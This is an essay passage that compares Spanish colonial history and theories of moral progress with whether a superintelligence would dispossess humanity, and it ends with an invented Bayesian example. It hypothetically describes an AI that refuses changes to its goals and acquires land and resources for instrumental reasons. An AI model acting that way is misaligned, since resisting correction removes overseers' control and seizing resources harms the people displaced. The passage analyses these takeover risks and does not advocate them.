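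The ban on inheriting encomiendas caused the most trouble, because colonists had expected to leave them to their children. Colonists in Peru rebelled. In Mexico, the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, avoided a rebellion by not enforcing the provisions that colonists objected to. Burkholder, in *New Laws of 1542*, adds that the Crown gave way in 1545 and let holders pass on their encomiendas for another generation.

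The laws still did some good. After 1542, Indigenous people whom Spaniards had enslaved and brought to Spain could sue for their freedom. Lillo Castañ notes that Spanish lawyers represented dozens of them and used the exceptions for women and children in the 1534 order. Spain had few owners, they were far from the mines, and the courts were close to the king.

### Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles halted his own conquests to find out whether they were just, which few conquerors have done. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, he asked a panel of more than a dozen theologians, officials and administrators to hear both sides in Valladolid that August. Las Casas spoke against the conquests. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who had translated Aristotle, defended them.

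Rolena Adorno has argued that the purpose of this debate was to define a just war, according to *Defending the Conquest*, an edition of a conquistador's writings, though writers often describe it as a debate about whether Indigenous Americans were human. If she is right, the false-belief argument is weaker. The pope had already declared that the Indians were human, and the Crown had already called them its free vassals, but the defenders of conquest moved to other grounds.

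One of those grounds was human sacrifice. Las Casas answered that offering up a life, the most valuable thing anyone has, showed religious feeling, not irrationality. He asked whether the Spanish had not sacrificed captives themselves in antiquity, and he thought war and slavery were greater evils. Lyons (2023), in *Human rights, Christianity and conquest*, doubts that the debate changed any minds. The panel met again in 1551 without declaring a winner, and at least one judge did not deliver his opinion until 1557. Conquests went on, but in 1573 Philip II banned the word "conquest" from the rules for new expeditions and told officials to write "pacification" instead.

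Both speakers at Valladolid were highly educated and had access to much the same evidence. Two men are a small sample, but their disagreement gives no sign that learning alone made people kinder. Las Casas had changed his mind, so persuasion was possible. He had also lived among the people he came to defend, while Sepúlveda never crossed the Atlantic.

### Slow persuasion or changing interests

A defender of the false-belief argument can answer that fifty years is too short a test. Michael Huemer, a philosopher who believes in objective moral truths, gives the best version of this reply in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He observes that over the centuries people around the world have turned against slavery, torture, conquest, and racial and sexual discrimination. These changes all fit an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless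 violence. Huemer thinks the shift is too coherent to be a coincidence and too fast to be explained by genetic evolution. He thinks people changed their minds mainly because the older attitudes were wrong.

He attributes the delay to culture, which has such a strong hold that hardly anyone can reject all of their society's errors at once. But some people in each generation recognise slightly more of these errors than their neighbours do. They tend to be more reflective and influential than average, and they shift opinion a little, so the next generation starts from a better position. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions in the seventeenth century but could not accept tolerating atheists, which became easier for people who had grown up with his ideas. On this account, Las Casas lost in 1550 but helped his view prevail in the twentieth century.

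Huemer applies this to empires, arguing that Britain gave up its colonies because the British had much more of a conscience than earlier conquerors, not because they lacked the power to hold on. He writes that Genghis Khan would probably have executed Gandhi. Huemer is partly right, since peaceful protest works best against people whom it can shame. But Britain was also deep in debt after the Second World War, and France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria before it left.

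In a dialogue in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), one character objects that Europeans had been colonising more and more since about 1450, so a philosopher in 1750 could have used Huemer's method to conclude that colonialism was an objective moral truth. Huemer could reasonably reply that people admired conquerors long before 1450, which is why Alexander is called "the Great", so the change after that date was mostly in ships, not in values. Still, the objection shows how much the method's conclusions depend on when someone applies it.

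Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, offers a rival explanation that needs no moral truths. He thinks the trends Huemer lists influenced one another, as when campaigns against racism grew out of campaigns against slavery. Societies also copied and pressured each other, and many of them became richer and more industrial at about the same time. The world wars then gave them a shared lesson in what racism and conquest could lead to. People also dislike inconsistency, so someone who already respects members of their own group may find it hard to explain why outsiders deserve less. (Hopster admits that this can go the other way, and that people sometimes restore consistency by excluding more of them.)

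He makes two points that fit the Spanish case well. First, people had disputed the morality of slavery long before the campaign to abolish it grew, and abolition succeeded only when wage labour offered employers a workable alternative. Second, moral change usually came from groups demanding what they were owed rather than from thinkers solving a puzzle.

Interests explain much of what happened in Spain. Tyler points out that the Spanish monarchs had struggled to gain power over the nobles at home and did not want a new nobility in America. Taking encomiendas away from colonists therefore served the Crown as well as the Indians. Between 1542 and 1545 colonists rebelled, but nobody found a better case for encomiendas. By 1551 the rebellions had begun to weaken Las Casas's influence at court. Humanitarians in London later also got further where settlers' own interests supported them.

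But interests don't explain everything. The Crown took a share of its colonies' wealth, so closing pearl fisheries and halting conquests would have cost it money, and Charles seems to have been at least partly sincere. A fair reading is that moral argument influenced what Spanish rulers wanted, while colonists had a good deal of control over what happened. A superintelligence that nobody could resist would get what it wanted, so its goals would matter far more than Charles's did.

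The main problem with applying either explanation to AI is that both are about human beings. Huemer explains the end of slavery partly by claiming that humans' moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and that humans tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust. He thinks people grasp moral truths with the same capacity for reasoning that lets them do mathematics. If so, a superintelligence might well work out that dispossessing people is wrong. Whether it would then stop depends on whether it cares, and Huemer's claim about abolishing injustice covers only humans. Bostrom similarly argues that even if anyone who fully understood morality would have to act on it, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever that understanding requires.

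The outlook for humans is no better on Hopster's account. If moral progress came from mutual dependence and from groups strong enough to press their claims, people who had lost all their leverage couldn't expect the same process to work for them.

### What the thesis takes away from each side

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. A mind could therefore understand suffering fully without coming to care about it, contrary to what many people hope. An AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes could correctly predict that if it adopted human feelings, it would enjoy them and never want to go back. But it would also predict that it would make fewer cubes, so it would refuse. People would likewise refuse a pill that made them obsessed with titanium cubes, even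 though they would be glad afterwards if they took it.

Bostrom remarks that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. Huemer's slow process depends on that drift, since children must be able to grow up with values their grandparents would have rejected. An AI that protected its goals would not go through the same process, however long it lived. Even Van Belle, who is hopeful enough to list moral principles that a conscious superintelligence might adopt, doesn't assume that more intelligent beings are more moral. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), he has low confidence that morality rises with consciousness, and mentions the saying that power corrupts.

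The orthogonality thesis is just as damaging to the argument that a superintelligence would want glory because Cortés did. If intelligence doesn't bring kindness, it doesn't bring greed, pride or a desire to rule either, and Pinker relies on this part of the thesis. Bostrom himself warns against projecting human motives onto machines. He repeats Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive.

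Bostrom thinks that assuming humanlike motives is a worse mistake with machines than with aliens. An alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, territory, its offspring and the standing of its group. Hawking's comparison with Columbus therefore suits his aliens better than it suits an AI, which could lack all of these motives.

A superintelligence without the settlers' motives would not necessarily be safe. Bostrom accepts that people accumulate wealth largely for status, but he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence with no rivals to impress would stop at a modest amount, because energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it or to calculate how to run it better. So a superintelligence might take land as settlers did without sharing any of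 their motives, but the reason to expect this is the instrumental convergence thesis, not the character of conquistadors.

Colonial history at least suggests that different aims can lead to similar behavior. The Spanish wanted gold and converts, the British government wanted somewhere to put convicts, American settlers wanted farms and Leopold wanted rubber, and all of them seized control of land and the people on it. These were all human aims, and money could serve most of them, so the range is narrow. But the record is more useful for this question than for testing whether intelligent minds are kind.

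### One conquest as evidence

A worked example gives some idea of how much the record should change anyone's mind. The figures are invented. Suppose there are two hypotheses:

- *Independence*: how capable a group is makes no difference to how benevolent it is.
- *Slight benevolence*: more capable groups are somewhat more benevolent.

Suppose also that when a stronger society meets a weaker one, it dispossesses the weaker one 90% of the time if independence is true and 70% of the time if slight benevolence is true. Then one case of dispossession favours independence by a ratio of

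0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3

Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, a person multiplies their earlier odds on independence by this ratio. Someone who began at 50% would move to about 56%.

Ten unrelated cases would each multiply the odds by about 1.3, or by about 12 in total, bringing the same person to 93%. But colonial cases are related, since the same few European powers account for most of them and learned from one another. Someone who knows that Britain dispossessed one people should strongly expect that it dispossessed the next, whichever hypothesis is true. If the chance of a second dispossession after a first is 98% under independence and 94% under slight benevolence, the second case favours independence by a ratio of only 1.04. Ten cases, with the first counted at about 1.3 and the rest at 1.04, together multiply the odds by about 1.9.

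| Belief in independence beforehand | After one case | After ten linked cases | After ten separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 17% | 58% |
| 50% | 56% | 65% | 93% |
| 90% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

When the cases are linked, reading about ten conquests hardly moves someone who began with a credence of 10% or someone who began at 90%, so the two still disagree.

Each exception would carry more weight than each conquest. If a stronger society spares a weaker one 10% of the time under independence and 30% of the time under slight benevolence, one such case favours slight benevolence by a ratio of 3, enough to outweigh four dispossessions. Tonga kept its land, but the likely reasons, such as its central authority, fit both hypotheses about equally well. To count as evidence of benevolence, a case would need a stronger society that could easily have taken everything, wanted to, and held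 back.

The evidence is weaker still for two reasons. First, Miller chose every case in his catalogue because it ended badly. A case chosen that way was certain to end badly under either hypothesis, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the case adds no evidence. Second, the 70% figure assumes that guns and ships are the kind of capability that might make people kinder. If only intelligence is, and the conquerors were no more intelligent than the conquered, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour and the ratio is again 1.
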